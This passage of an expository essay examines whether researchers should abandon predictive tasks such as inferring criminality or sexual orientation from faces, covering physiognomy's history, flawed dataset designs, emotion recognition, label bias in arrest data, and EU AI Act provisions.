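# Ruling out research questions as a response to encoded bias

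## What it means to put a research question off limits

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers and companies use it, among other things, to guess facts about people, such as whether a patient will fall ill or an applicant will do well in a job. These are predictive tasks, in which developers train a model to guess one fact about a person (the target) from other data about them. The data come from a world in which some groups fare worse than others, and prejudiced people made many of the recorded decisions. As a result, the models often reproduce unfair treatment, a problem called encoded bias.

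Most work on encoded bias tries to fix the models. Some researchers argue that for certain tasks this is the wrong response. Their standard examples are guessing from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal, or whether someone is gay. They argue that scientists should not pursue such questions. Their opponents answer that this would prevent people from gaining knowledge, including the knowledge that exposes bias in the first place.

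### How bias gets into a model

Training starts with records of past cases. For each person, developers collect features (such as work history or the pixels of a photograph) and a label, which is the recorded value of the target, such as "convicted" or "not convicted". An algorithm adjusts the model until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on cases they held back, and if the match is good enough, they use it on people whose labels nobody knows yet. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the labels are right, so a high test score shows only that the model reproduces them.

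Bias is easiest to see when it enters through the sample. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector gets better at detecting their smiles. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it seldom picks women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the problem is in the labels. The model was trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. Those ratings are a proxy for suitability, a measurable stand-in for it, and they reflect the raters' prejudice. Arrests are a proxy for crime in the same way.

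Categories introduce another kind of bias, because developers must decide the possible answers in advance. Software that reads emotions from faces usually sorts every expression into one of a few basic emotions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022) describes the theory behind that list as thoroughly discredited and attributes its popularity to how easy it is to code. The software labels a job applicant who is both nervous and amused as one or the other, and collecting more photographs would not add categories.

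The choice of what to predict can also encode bias. One widely used American health algorithm was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but its developers had it predict spending. Zhang and Coston (2026) recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the cost predictions looked sound for both Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so cost was a good measure of the care patients received but a poor measure of the care they needed.

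A subtler version of the same mistake occurs when past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. Child-welfare workers must judge how likely a child is to come to harm if they do not investigate. They need E[Y(0) | X], where X is the information in the file and Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome. Because Y includes the outcomes of children whom an investigation helped, the model can rate as safe the children who most need one. Zhang and Coston describe correcting this by training only on cases that nobody investigated. This works if X captures everything that influenced both the earlier decisions and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of not being investigated.

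Analysts now leave some of these choices to language models. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such predictors. Without a hint, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 made the correction in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks, while five newer ones made it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99–100%, so models can repair the flaw reliably if the person writing the prompt knows to ask for it.

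These faults all arise in making the dataset, but Suresh and Guttag also describe historical bias, which does not. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but some people would still have objected to it. Better measurement cannot settle whether they were right, because that is a judgement about what the search engine ought to show.

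### Facial analysis and face recognition

The most disputed tasks involve faces, where two technologies are easily confused. Face recognition establishes who a person is by comparing an image with stored ones, as when police match a crowd against a watchlist or a phone checks its owner's face. Facial analysis infers something about the person, such as age, mood or sexual orientation, and need not identify anybody. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the EU's AI Act, also distinguishes biometric identification and verification from "emotion recognition" and "biometric categorisation", which means assigning people to categories based on bodily data. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the US government's tests of such software, now have separate tracks for verifying identity and analysing images.

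The distinction between facial recognition and facial analysis matters because they can go wrong in different ways. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer that anyone could, in principle, find out. Facial analysis covers a much wider range of judgments. An age estimate can be checked against a birth certificate, but the label "trustworthy" rests on somebody's opinion and "criminal" on a court's decision, which is why studies of criminality are accused of reviving physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

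Public debate often conflates facial analysis with facial recognition. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM later reported improvements. The audit, along with the research and campaigning that followed, also helped lead governments to limit or prohibit facial recognition in several settings.

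### Four responses, and who can make them

That episode includes two of the four responses to encoded bias, repairing the model and restricting its use. Microsoft and IBM repaired their models. The researchers who exposed the health-cost algorithm later built a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports was both fairer and more accurate. The governments restricted use, which limits what people may do with a model without changing it. Companies sometimes restrict themselves. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, stopped analysing candidates' faces in January 2021, a decision the Tony Blair Institute attributes to concern about the firm's reputation.

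A third response is to do the research and withhold some of the results. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, collects examples. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, smallest version first, for fear of disinformation and spam. John Leuner repeated a study that had predicted sexual orientation from facial images and published his findings, but did not disclose the source of his photographs. Researchers can choose how much to withhold. They can publish only the idea, a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model or a finished product, and each step in that sequence makes the work easier to copy.

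The last response is to leave the question unstudied, so that there are no findings to withhold. Hagendorff calls this "collective scientific ignorance", a term he takes from the philosopher Seumas Miller, and doubts that it can be applied widely. Most machine-learning methods have countless uses, so he thinks only very specific strands of applied research are candidates, and even there a limit would restrict scientific freedom.

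In machine learning, this last response overlaps with the others. A historian doesn't have to build anything to ask whether people once believed in criminal faces. A computer scientist who wants to know whether a model can predict a trait from a face generally has to train one to try, so the system exists by the end of the study. Asking the question is therefore nearly the same as building a prototype, though selling the prototype is a separate act.

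The effect of ruling out a question also depends on who does it. A single team can quietly decline to study something, but that binds nobody else. Emily Cantrell and three colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models ... Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, considered whether predicting each outcome could help or harm many people before deciding whether to include it. A journal or conference can refuse papers on a topic, which takes away much of the reward for the work but leaves people free to do it. A funder can refuse money, which matters most when research is expensive, and training a model on photographs from the internet may not be. Only a state can forbid everyone in its territory to do the work and punish those who continue. Someone may therefore think that a researcher has a strong moral reason to abstain and still oppose a ban.

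A reason to ban the sale or use of a system may not be a reason to ban research on it, as the EU AI Act shows. The Act prohibits selling or using systems that categorise individuals by inferring race, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other traits from biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which summarises the official guidelines, the reason is that such inferences, sometimes made without a person's knowledge, lead to discrimination and undermine dignity and privacy. But *Article 2* exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research from the whole Act, and *Recital 25* gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason. A university group could train a model to guess sexual orientation from portraits, purely for a study, without breaching the Act, although data-protection law would still apply. A company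 that sold the same model for targeting advertisements would be breaking the law.

Legislators even treat the same sensitive facts differently depending on why they are used. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, and so lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data for that purpose, under strict safeguards. None of this shows that the university study would be a good idea, because the exemption settles only what is legal, and the researchers still have to decide whether the study is morally right.

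### How the question reached the field

Researchers who study bias in algorithms discussed the matter in Barcelona on 29 January 2020, at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (then known as FAT*), the field's main academic meeting. According to FAT*'s announcement of the session, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (2020), it ran for 90 minutes in the plenary room, half on when to refuse and half on how. Speakers came from universities, campaign-minded research institutes, Facebook, Google and OpenAI. One chair on the stage was kept empty for audience members who wanted to join in, and whenever someone took it, a speaker had to leave.

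The organisers, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), explained their purpose in a one-page abstract, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*. They observed that the field had mostly worked on adjusting models and systems, while campaigners were demanding moratoria on facial recognition and technology workers were protesting against their employers' contracts. They posed three groups of questions. The first was about what the field could learn from older scholarship on the social character of technology. The second was about how engineers should decide whether a doubtful task is morally acceptable and defend that decision to their superiors, and whether intuition alone is enough. The third was about who has the power to refuse, since engineers and students may raise the alarm but somebody above them usually decides, and about whether a refusal is meant to be permanent or to last until rules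 are in place.

One speaker's slide about plans to use facial and emotion recognition in American schools was titled "When Not to Deploy (Yet)". The word "yet" implies that deployment could become acceptable later. Refusing a technology until the rules or software improve is different in kind from refusing it regardless of any improvement, and people who sign the same moratorium may disagree about which they are supporting.

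The session's title covers only designing, building and deploying systems. Ruling out research into the underlying question would go further, and Abebe and colleagues gave a reason for caution about that at the same conference. They argued that people can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure injustice without claiming to cure it, and their examples included the audit by Buolamwini and Gebru.

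### Forbidden knowledge and the thesis in dispute

The idea that some things are better left unknown is much older than computing. Hagendorff distinguishes three reasons for forbidding knowledge. The first is the nature of the knowledge itself, as in the story of Eve and the tree, and is mostly religious. The second is the method needed to get it, as when only a cruel experiment on human beings would give the answer. The third is what would follow if people had it. Hagendorff considers only the third, and he concludes that no list of forbidden topics holds for all times and places, because the harm depends on the society that receives the knowledge. For example, predicting sexual orientation is more dangerous where the police would use the predictions.

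Objections to predictive tasks mostly concern consequences too. Some concern methods, such as collecting photographs of people without their consent. Another common objection, which fits none of the three versions, is that the study will present an error as a finding. If faces carry no information about criminal character, a study of criminal faces yields no knowledge to forbid.

The disputed thesis is that researchers should decline some predictive tasks because every way of carrying them out reproduces harm. This is a strong claim because it covers even versions of a task that nobody has tried. Evidence that existing models are biased, or that several attempts to repair them have failed, is therefore not enough to establish it. One harmless version of a task would refute the claim for that task. The claim is also narrow, since it concerns only some tasks and is compatible with a great deal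 of research on bias.

Four grounds might support putting a research question off limits. First, the target may be invalid, because the label does not capture the trait it names or the data cannot reveal that trait. Second, the bias may be impossible to remove, because every obtainable label contains the prejudice. Third, accurate predictions may be dangerous. For example, a government that persecutes gay people could use a working detector of sexual orientation to identify them. Fourth, the inquiry itself may do harm, because treating a group's criminality or worth as an open question may stigmatise its members whatever the answer is.

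Critics of a single study often make several of these arguments at once, and the arguments are not always consistent. A model that cannot detect sexual orientation cannot be dangerous because of its accuracy. It may still be dangerous, since people can act on a false prediction as readily as on a true one. The Tony Blair Institute warns that software could wrongly out someone in this way. But that danger comes from misplaced trust in the tool, and exposing the tool's errors might address it better than silence would.

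## Predicting criminality and character from faces

Critics of research that claims to predict criminality from faces usually argue first that a photograph of a face does not contain the information the researchers say they extracted from it. If the critics are right, a high accuracy score must have some other source, and much of the dispute is about what that source is.

### Physiognomy before computers

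*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the practice of reading character from faces to Babylonian omens that linked facial features to the course of a person's life. Greek writers made it a formal doctrine in the fifth century BCE, according to Spanton and Guest's *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022), and it became very popular in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Its best-known promoter was Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss theologian who collected and classified facial features so that people could judge individuals by them. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, draw on Sharrona Pearl's history to explain its appeal in Victorian Britain. People who had moved to growing industrial cities wanted quick rules for dealing with strangers, and anybody could become an expert in it.

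Cesare Lombroso, who founded the Positivist School of criminology in the nineteenth century, applied the idea to crime. He taught that criminals are born, with inherited flaws that show in their anatomy as well as their behaviour. The US National Library of Medicine exhibits pictures from a 1911 book about his work that show instruments used on convicts, including an algometer, which measures sensitivity to pain. According to Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, other scientists eventually rejected his research because it lacked valid control groups. Without them, nobody could tell whether the features he found in criminals were rarer in other people.

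In the 1870s Francis Galton, the English scientist who popularised eugenics, layered photographic portraits of convicts over one another, hoping to reveal a criminal type. He found that the blended faces looked more respectable than the individual men. Goldenfein's *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) notes that a 1962 study also built composites, using 730 portraits of criminals sorted into sixteen categories of crime. Researchers have justified physiognomy by genetics, social psychology and the evolutionary value of snap judgements, but Goldenfein finds that no stable and accepted theory ever emerged.

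The Nazis used physiognomy to support ethnic persecution, and its scientific reputation collapsed after the war. Some American legislators treated phrenology, the branch concerned with the skull, as a swindle. Georgia's legal code lets counties forbid people to practise it for money, along with fortune-telling and palmistry, but such a ban does not prevent anyone from studying skulls.

### Wu and Zhang's experiment

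In November 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted a paper online reporting that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They later added a reply to their critics, and the paper and reply now appear together as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016).

Wu and Zhang used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. They labelled 1,126 of the photographs "non-criminal". A program had collected these from the internet, and most had been taken for the websites of employers such as law firms and estate agencies. The men in them ranged from waiters and truck drivers to doctors and professors. Wu and Zhang labelled the other 730 photographs "criminal". A city police department supplied 400 of these under a confidentiality agreement, and 330 came from notices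 of wanted suspects published by national and provincial authorities. The paper describes all 730 men as convicted criminals, although police were still looking for 45% of them.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones. They then trained four kinds of classifier, which are models that sort cases into categories. For each kind, they divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and rotated until every part had served as the test. The best was a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns directly from pixels. It classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate, because that was the share of non-criminals in the set.

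They also looked for features that separated the groups. On average, the upper lips of the "criminals" were 23.4% more curved, the inner corners of their eyes were 5.6% closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller. But when they averaged all the faces in each group, the two composites looked almost the same, much as Galton's composites of convicts had looked like ordinary people. They concluded that law-abiding men resemble one another more than criminals do.

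The reaction surprised them. They replied that they had meant the work for purely academic discussion, had expected to refute physiognomy, and strongly opposed any practical use of the method. They conceded that treating a conviction as the truth about a person was "a serious oversight". They also admitted that they could not control for social class and guessed that doing so would lower the accuracy.

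Part of their defence was arithmetical. They accused journalists of ignoring the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait in question. Let C mean that a man is a criminal, N that he is not, and + that the classifier flags him. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | +) = P(+ | C) P(C) / [P(+ | C) P(C) + P(+ | N) (1 − P(C))].

Wu and Zhang put the classifier's chance of flagging a criminal at 0.89 and its chance of flagging anyone else at 0.07. They used China's crime rate, 0.0036, as the base rate. With these figures, a man flagged by the classifier has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. In a population of 100,000 men, the classifier would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and nearly 7,000 of the other men.

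They offered this figure to reassure their critics, but it means that a police force using the classifier would suspect about 22 innocent men for every criminal. It should reassure only people who feared that the classifier would work. The calculation also assumes that the rates of 89% and 7% result from differences between the men's faces. If they result from differences between the photographs instead, nothing is known about how the classifier would treat men in the street.

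### How a classifier learns the source of a photograph

Bowyer and colleagues think that models that appear to predict criminality from faces are detecting differences between the photographs. A neural network reduces its errors by using whatever separates the labels in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with faces. The researchers imagine a dataset in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A model could reach 100% accuracy on it by learning hat colour. Testing on held-out pictures would not expose the mistake, because the hats in those pictures match the labels too.

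When all the photographs with one label come from one source and all those with the other label come from elsewhere, any trace of origin predicts the label perfectly. Bowyer and colleagues found several such traces in a 2020 study by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, who had reported 97% accuracy and later agreed to retract their paper. All the "criminal" pictures were police photographs from a single American government collection. They were prints digitised with one model of camera, and the files had been greyscale from the start and were in a lossless format. The "non-criminal" pictures came from five other collections. They were colour photographs taken directly of live people and stored in a lossy format, and Hashemi and Hall had converted them to greyscale themselves. Hashemi and Hall knew that the sources differed but thought that this might have helped the classifier only slightly.

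Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 of the police photographs Hashemi and Hall had used and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of faces. It was 95.86% accurate on held-out pictures. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection, and it labelled 63% of them criminal, though almost none of the people pictured were likely to have a conviction. The test shows that a dataset built like Hashemi and Hall's can produce nearly the same score without any information about criminality, so their score is no evidence for their conclusion. It does not prove that their network worked the same way.

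Researchers studying subjects other than crime have made the same mistake. In one dataset for detecting whether two people are related, the two pictures of each pair of relatives were cropped from the same photograph. A program that only compared the colours of the two pictures outperformed several published methods.

Wu and Zhang's study is a less clear-cut case, because they took precautions. They removed traces of image compression, and when they added visible noise to hide any signature of the camera, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above 61%. But noise does not hide facial expressions. Someone posing for a law firm's website has a reason to look approachable, and critics suggested that the classifier was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter differences between a relaxed and a strained expression. They added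 that their Chinese students saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. In saying so they conceded much of the critics' point, since a relaxed look may reflect the occasion of the photograph.

Their main check was to assign the labels at random and train again. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that overfitting (memorising quirks of the training pictures) could not explain the original result. The check cannot support that conclusion, because no classifier can predict test labels decided by a coin toss, however badly it has overfitted. Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with the source of the pictures, so the check would give the same result if the original classifier had learned nothing except the source. Training a classifier to separate the 330 wanted notices from the 400 police pictures would be more informative. Both sets are labelled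 "criminal", so success would suggest that the classifier could detect where a picture came from.

Some critics also made a mistake about the police pictures. Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrection of phrenology?* (2020) describes them as mugshots, but Wu and Zhang say they were ordinary government identity portraits. The objection still holds because it requires only that the two sources differ.

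Experiments on human judges have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a study in which people seemed able to tell criminals from others by their faces, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the rest showed students on a campus. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports that people guessed social class correctly about 57% of the time from dating-site pictures but 51.5% of the time from pictures taken under standardised conditions, so most of what they had picked up was in the photograph rather than the face.

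### Why conviction is not a bodily trait

Bowyer and colleagues' other objection concerns the label, and better photographs would not answer it. They imagine five pictures of one man. He has never thought of crime in picture A, has decided to commit one in B, has committed it in C, is in prison in D and has been released in E. A developer has to decide which pictures to label "criminal". A developer who labels all five must believe that the man was born a criminal and that his face showed it. One who starts at B must believe that his intention changed his face, and one who starts at D must believe that the guilty verdict changed it.

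Another problem is that who counts as a criminal depends on the law, which can change overnight without any change in people's faces. A person who smokes cannabis may be breaking American federal law while obeying state law, and marital rape became a crime in the US states only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

This argument rules out a general detector of criminality, but not every statistical association between faces and convictions. Courts convict more men than women, and software can usually tell men from women, so a classifier tested on the whole population would probably beat chance. Signs of poverty in skin, teeth or grooming could have a similar effect. Bowyer and colleagues mention a 2018 study that took all its pictures from the same source and found that people could pick out convicts slightly better than chance. The study concluded that context outside the face probably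 drove many of the judgements, and warned against using the results in criminal justice except to understand how people perceive faces.

Faces can also predict convictions without revealing anything about character. If jurors distrust men with a certain look, they will convict those men more often, and a model trained on the verdicts will learn to predict convictions from that look. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, a 2017 essay on the history of physiognomy and its return in machine learning, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov call this kind of process the "laundering" of human prejudice, because the software makes the prejudice seem objective. Wu and Zhang's abstract, for example, describes their method as free of any bias from human observers, although people had produced every label.

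It would at least make sense to ask about verdicts, such as whether convicted men look different from unconvicted men of the same age and class, photographed in the same way. If they do, that might be evidence against the courts. Wu and Zhang said in their reply that they had thought their results could matter to social science for roughly this reason. But they had published them as evidence that software can infer criminality.

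### Trustworthiness in portraits

A study of paintings shows how much can depend on what researchers say they have measured. In 2020, Lou Safra and three colleagues trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of faces as people would, and applied it to portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The ratings rose over time, which the team took to suggest that trust in European society had grown as democracy grew and violence declined.

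Spanton and Guest object that looking trustworthy, being trustworthy and trusting others are different things. Safra's team later added a note that the algorithm rated only perceived trustworthiness, but a change in how sitters look does not show that people trusted one another more. Wealthy people commissioned most portraits, and the algorithm imitated the ratings of modern participants, mostly from rich Western countries. Sixteenth-century Europeans may not have shared their impressions. Even for real faces, the algorithm's ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The link with democratic values was not statistically significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared after the team allowed for the passage of time.

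These criticisms would have been enough to refute the historical claim, but Spanton and Guest go further. They call the algorithm physiognomy even if it reflects only perceptions, because it turns a human bias into a system. That seems too broad. Alexander Todorov, who co-wrote *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, has built models of which faces people find trustworthy, and he is among the sharpest critics of the belief that such impressions are accurate. Researchers need to measure such impressions to show that voters or juries favour certain faces, though a model that supports sound research on this prejudice can also be used to make bad inferences about character.

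### Impossible tasks and physiognomic AI

Two legal and policy papers turn such criticisms into general categories. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 reported failures of AI systems and argues that debates about ethics too often assume that the systems work. One of its categories of failure is "impossible tasks", which no system could perform, however well built.

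They call a task conceptually impossible when no plausible connection exists between the data and the target. Their leading example is inferring criminality from appearance. A task is practically impossible when the target makes sense but developers cannot get the data they need. Predicting crime is an example, because accurate records of when and where all crimes occur do not exist. Practical impossibility can depend on who is attempting the task. American medical records, for example, are so fragmented and so geared to billing that some tasks may be impossible for developers in the United States but feasible in a country with better records.

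Conceptual impossibility would be the stronger reason to abandon a task, but it is harder to establish. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these critiques sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may also need to show more ordinary failures. They are mainly interested in products. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so they want regulators to treat false claims about it as deception. A failed experiment, however, may still produce useful knowledge.

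Stark and Hutson reject a much larger class of systems. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to take people's physical or behavioural characteristics and infer, or rank them by, their body composition, legally protected status, perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes. These characteristics include heart rate and gait as well as faces. The definition covers software that estimates body mass index from a photograph, which Bowyer and colleagues regard as sound. Stark and Hutson accept that they group benign technologies with harmful ones, but reply that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic principles, and that all of them could discriminate and so need close scrutiny.

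They conclude that physiognomic AI is unjust in principle and that legislators should abolish it. In their view, rules about consent or human review would make things worse by changing the debate from whether to use these systems to how. They compare regulated use to measuring people's skulls and grading their worth with a supervisor present. Subjecting everyone to physiognomy equally would not help either.

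The comparison is persuasive where the inference is worthless and the stakes are high, as with inferences from skulls, but less persuasive for the whole class. Something that might discriminate deserves scrutiny, but abolishing it requires evidence that it does discriminate or that no safeguard could prevent it from doing so. The case for abolition is therefore different for a body-mass estimate than for a criminality score. Stark and Hutson say that physiognomic claims should be anathema to researchers, yet the laws they propose mostly concern what firms may sell and what businesses open to the public may use. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an app that took one user's broad jaw as a sign of long-term commitment. Consumer law would suit such an app, and applying it would not require a ban on research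 into facial features.

### Emotion recognition as the disputed case

Emotion recognition is harder to dismiss than criminality detection, because people's faces do move when they feel things. The critics disagree about it. Bowyer and colleagues list it among the sound uses of facial analysis, saying that known arrangements of the features correspond to particular emotions and that nobody assumes an emotion in one picture is permanent. Stark and Hutson count it as physiognomic AI. They rely on a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which concluded that smiles, scowls and frowns do not reliably show that a person is happy, angry or sad.

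The review challenged the assumption that each emotion has the same outward sign in every context, person and culture. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, reports that scientists have repeatedly rejected this assumption, which underlies much commercial software. Their rejection undermines products that infer anger from a single frame of video. Expressions may still carry some information, as when a scowl is weak evidence of anger, and perhaps a useful amount when the software also has data about the person and the situation.

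The disagreement is partly about what the software is supposed to detect. Software can detect a smile, and anyone looking at the picture can check the result, but the picture cannot establish whether the person is happy. If developers ask strangers to label the pictures, they measure how happy people look, and treating that as a measure of how happy people are repeats the confusion between perceived and real trustworthiness. Asking the people in the pictures how they felt is a better test of the link between face and feeling, though people may misreport their feelings.

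Sharma's survey of the field shows little agreement on what should follow. Some computer scientists found that the software worked less well for certain age groups and called for more inclusive development. Others doubt that it measures emotion at all. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in 2019 that the technology had "markedly shaky foundations", but recommended prohibiting it only in high-stakes decisions. The Brookings Institution wanted it out of federal law enforcement but thought it might have valuable uses that deserved more research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an outright ban, while the EU prohibited it in workplaces and schools. Several of these bodies had roughly the same doubts about validity but reached different conclusions, so something else must explain the difference.

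### From "invalid" to "do not ask"

The argument from validity is that faces reveal nothing about criminal character, so any study that reports otherwise is mistaken, and researchers should therefore not pursue the question. The last step does not follow, because scientists routinely test false hypotheses and often cannot know they are false until somebody has tested them. Barrett and her colleagues could reject the simple theory of emotional expression only because others had studied it.

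Wu and Zhang made a version of this defence when they wrote that a low success rate would have refuted the idea that faces reveal social traits. But their design was unlikely to produce a low rate, since any difference between police pictures and web pictures would raise it.

Bowyer and colleagues think the project is doomed, but they describe some fairer tests for readers who disagree. A researcher could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people from the same group photograph. An independent party would keep the test pictures and limit the number of attempts, so that nobody could keep adjusting a model until it succeeded by chance. If such a study found nothing, it would be better evidence against physiognomy than any flaw in Wu and Zhang's dataset.

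Someone who still wants researchers to abstain could add that the matter is settled. Wu and Zhang's own formula helps show what would follow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred hypotheses about faces and character is true, that a study confirms a true one 90% of the time, and that mismatched photographs lead it to confirm a false one 50% of the time. Fewer than 2% of the confirmations would then be correct. Better controls that cut the rate of false confirmations to 5% would raise that figure only to about 15%. Journals would have good reason to distrust positive findings, and funders would have good reason to spend their money elsewhere. Bowyer and colleagues also mention wasted effort, but they call it the most innocuous of the dangers. Saying that research is a poor use of time is a much weaker objection than saying it is wrong to do.

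If "criminality" is not a trait that people have, no experiment can discover whether faces reveal it, and declining to study the question loses no knowledge. This is a good reason to drop the question as worded, but it doesn't apply to the related question of how faces relate to verdicts, which has an answer.

The other possible premise is harm, which provides most of the argument's support. Bowyer and colleagues fear that governments and employers will believe the illusion and sort people by it. The fear is realistic. Sharma notes that an Israeli company, Faception, claims to tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist. A published accuracy of 89% or 97% gives such claims respectability they would otherwise lack, and the people the software picks out would suffer the consequences of the error.

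A recent dispute concerns a prediction that looks equally invalid but threatens no social group. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported that AI can tell a person's blood type from a fingerprint. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) reported that two researchers in Australia, Lars Kooijman and Stephanie Summersby, had traced the images to a collection that contains no information about blood type. *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* (Phelan, 2026) reported that the collection holds 6,000 prints from 600 people, and that somebody had posted a version online with blood types attached. Sanivarapu Prasanth Vaidya, a lead author on one of the papers, said that his team had used the data in good faith. The publishers Elsevier and IEEE are investigating.

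Labels assigned by coin toss would have produced scores near chance, as they did for Wu and Zhang. These models were highly accurate, so they must have learned something about how the dataset was put together. Either the false blood types matched something in the image files, or copies of the same print appeared in both the training and the test data.

Kooijman and Summersby asked for the papers to be retracted. Phelan points out that their criticism was of the data, not the premise, which physiologists in Gujarat had already tested. The physiologists took blood samples and fingerprints from 224 people and reported in 2024 that they found no correlation between blood type and fingerprints. A mistaken blood type could kill a patient who needs a transfusion, but only if a hospital relies on the software. Testing the hypothesis on volunteers did not endanger or insult anyone.

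Bowyer and colleagues propose rejecting any paper in which the pictures for each label come from entirely different sources. This rule would have kept both criminality studies out of journals without forbidding the research question. It would not have caught the fingerprint papers, whose images all seem to come from one collection. For those, reviewers would also have had to ask who determined the blood types, and how.

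## Bias that better data or better algorithms cannot remove

A blood test could have shown whether the labels in the fingerprint studies were right. No such test exists for many of the things institutions want to predict about people. Police do not know about every offence, and employers rely largely on supervisors' opinions to judge who works well. If prejudice has shaped the only available labels, a larger dataset will contain more of the same prejudice and a better algorithm will reproduce it more faithfully, so on this view the bias is part of the task itself.

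A news article excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website reports that a growing number of researchers and campaigners think certain biased systems "should not be 'fixed,' but abandoned". Sarah Myers West, one of the researchers quoted in the article, objects to software that guesses sexual orientation because she considers it pseudoscience and a danger to gay people. Those would be reasons to abandon it even if it were unbiased. Kate Crawford, also quoted, objects that facial analysis services have attributed anger more often to Black people than to White people because human prejudice got into the training data. That is a reason to abandon the software only if nobody can get better data.

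### An error that an audit can miss

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 100 people in each group commit an offence. Police arrest 20% of the offenders in the first group and 40% in the second, perhaps because they patrol the second group's neighbourhoods more heavily. Developers who want to predict offending have only the arrest records, so their labels show 20 offenders in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will rate the second group twice as risky, at 4% against 2%, although the two groups offend equally often.

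An auditor who checks the model against the labels will find no errors in either group. The 140 offenders the police missed count as correct predictions of innocence. Ten times as much data would contain 200 and 400 arrests, which is the same ratio.

Some audits ignore the labels and compare how often a model selects people from each group. Raji and colleagues report that audits of hiring software mostly check whether the selection rate for a protected group passes an 80% threshold, and rarely mention whether the product predicts anything useful. Such an audit would reveal the difference between 2% and 4%, but not whether the difference was a mistake, because the labels would be identical if the second group contained 200 offenders and police arrested 20% of offenders everywhere.

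Information from outside the arrest records can separate the two cases. If police arrest only people who have offended, then for a person with characteristics x in group g,

P(arrest | x, g) = P(offence | x, g) × d(x, g),

where d is the share of such offenders whom police arrest. Anyone who knows d can divide by it. In the example, 20 ÷ 0.2 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100, and the bias disappears.

The correction is only as accurate as the rates it uses. Someone who assumed a rate of 30% for both groups would get 67 and 133, which preserves the false two-to-one ratio. The division also recovers only totals, so it cannot identify the 80 offenders missing from the first group's records. And if police catch people who sell drugs on the street more often than people who sell them at home, using one rate for the whole group will still make the street dealers look worse. The claim that harm is unavoidable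 therefore depends on the rates being unknown, or on there being no better target than arrests.

### Estimating the missing offences

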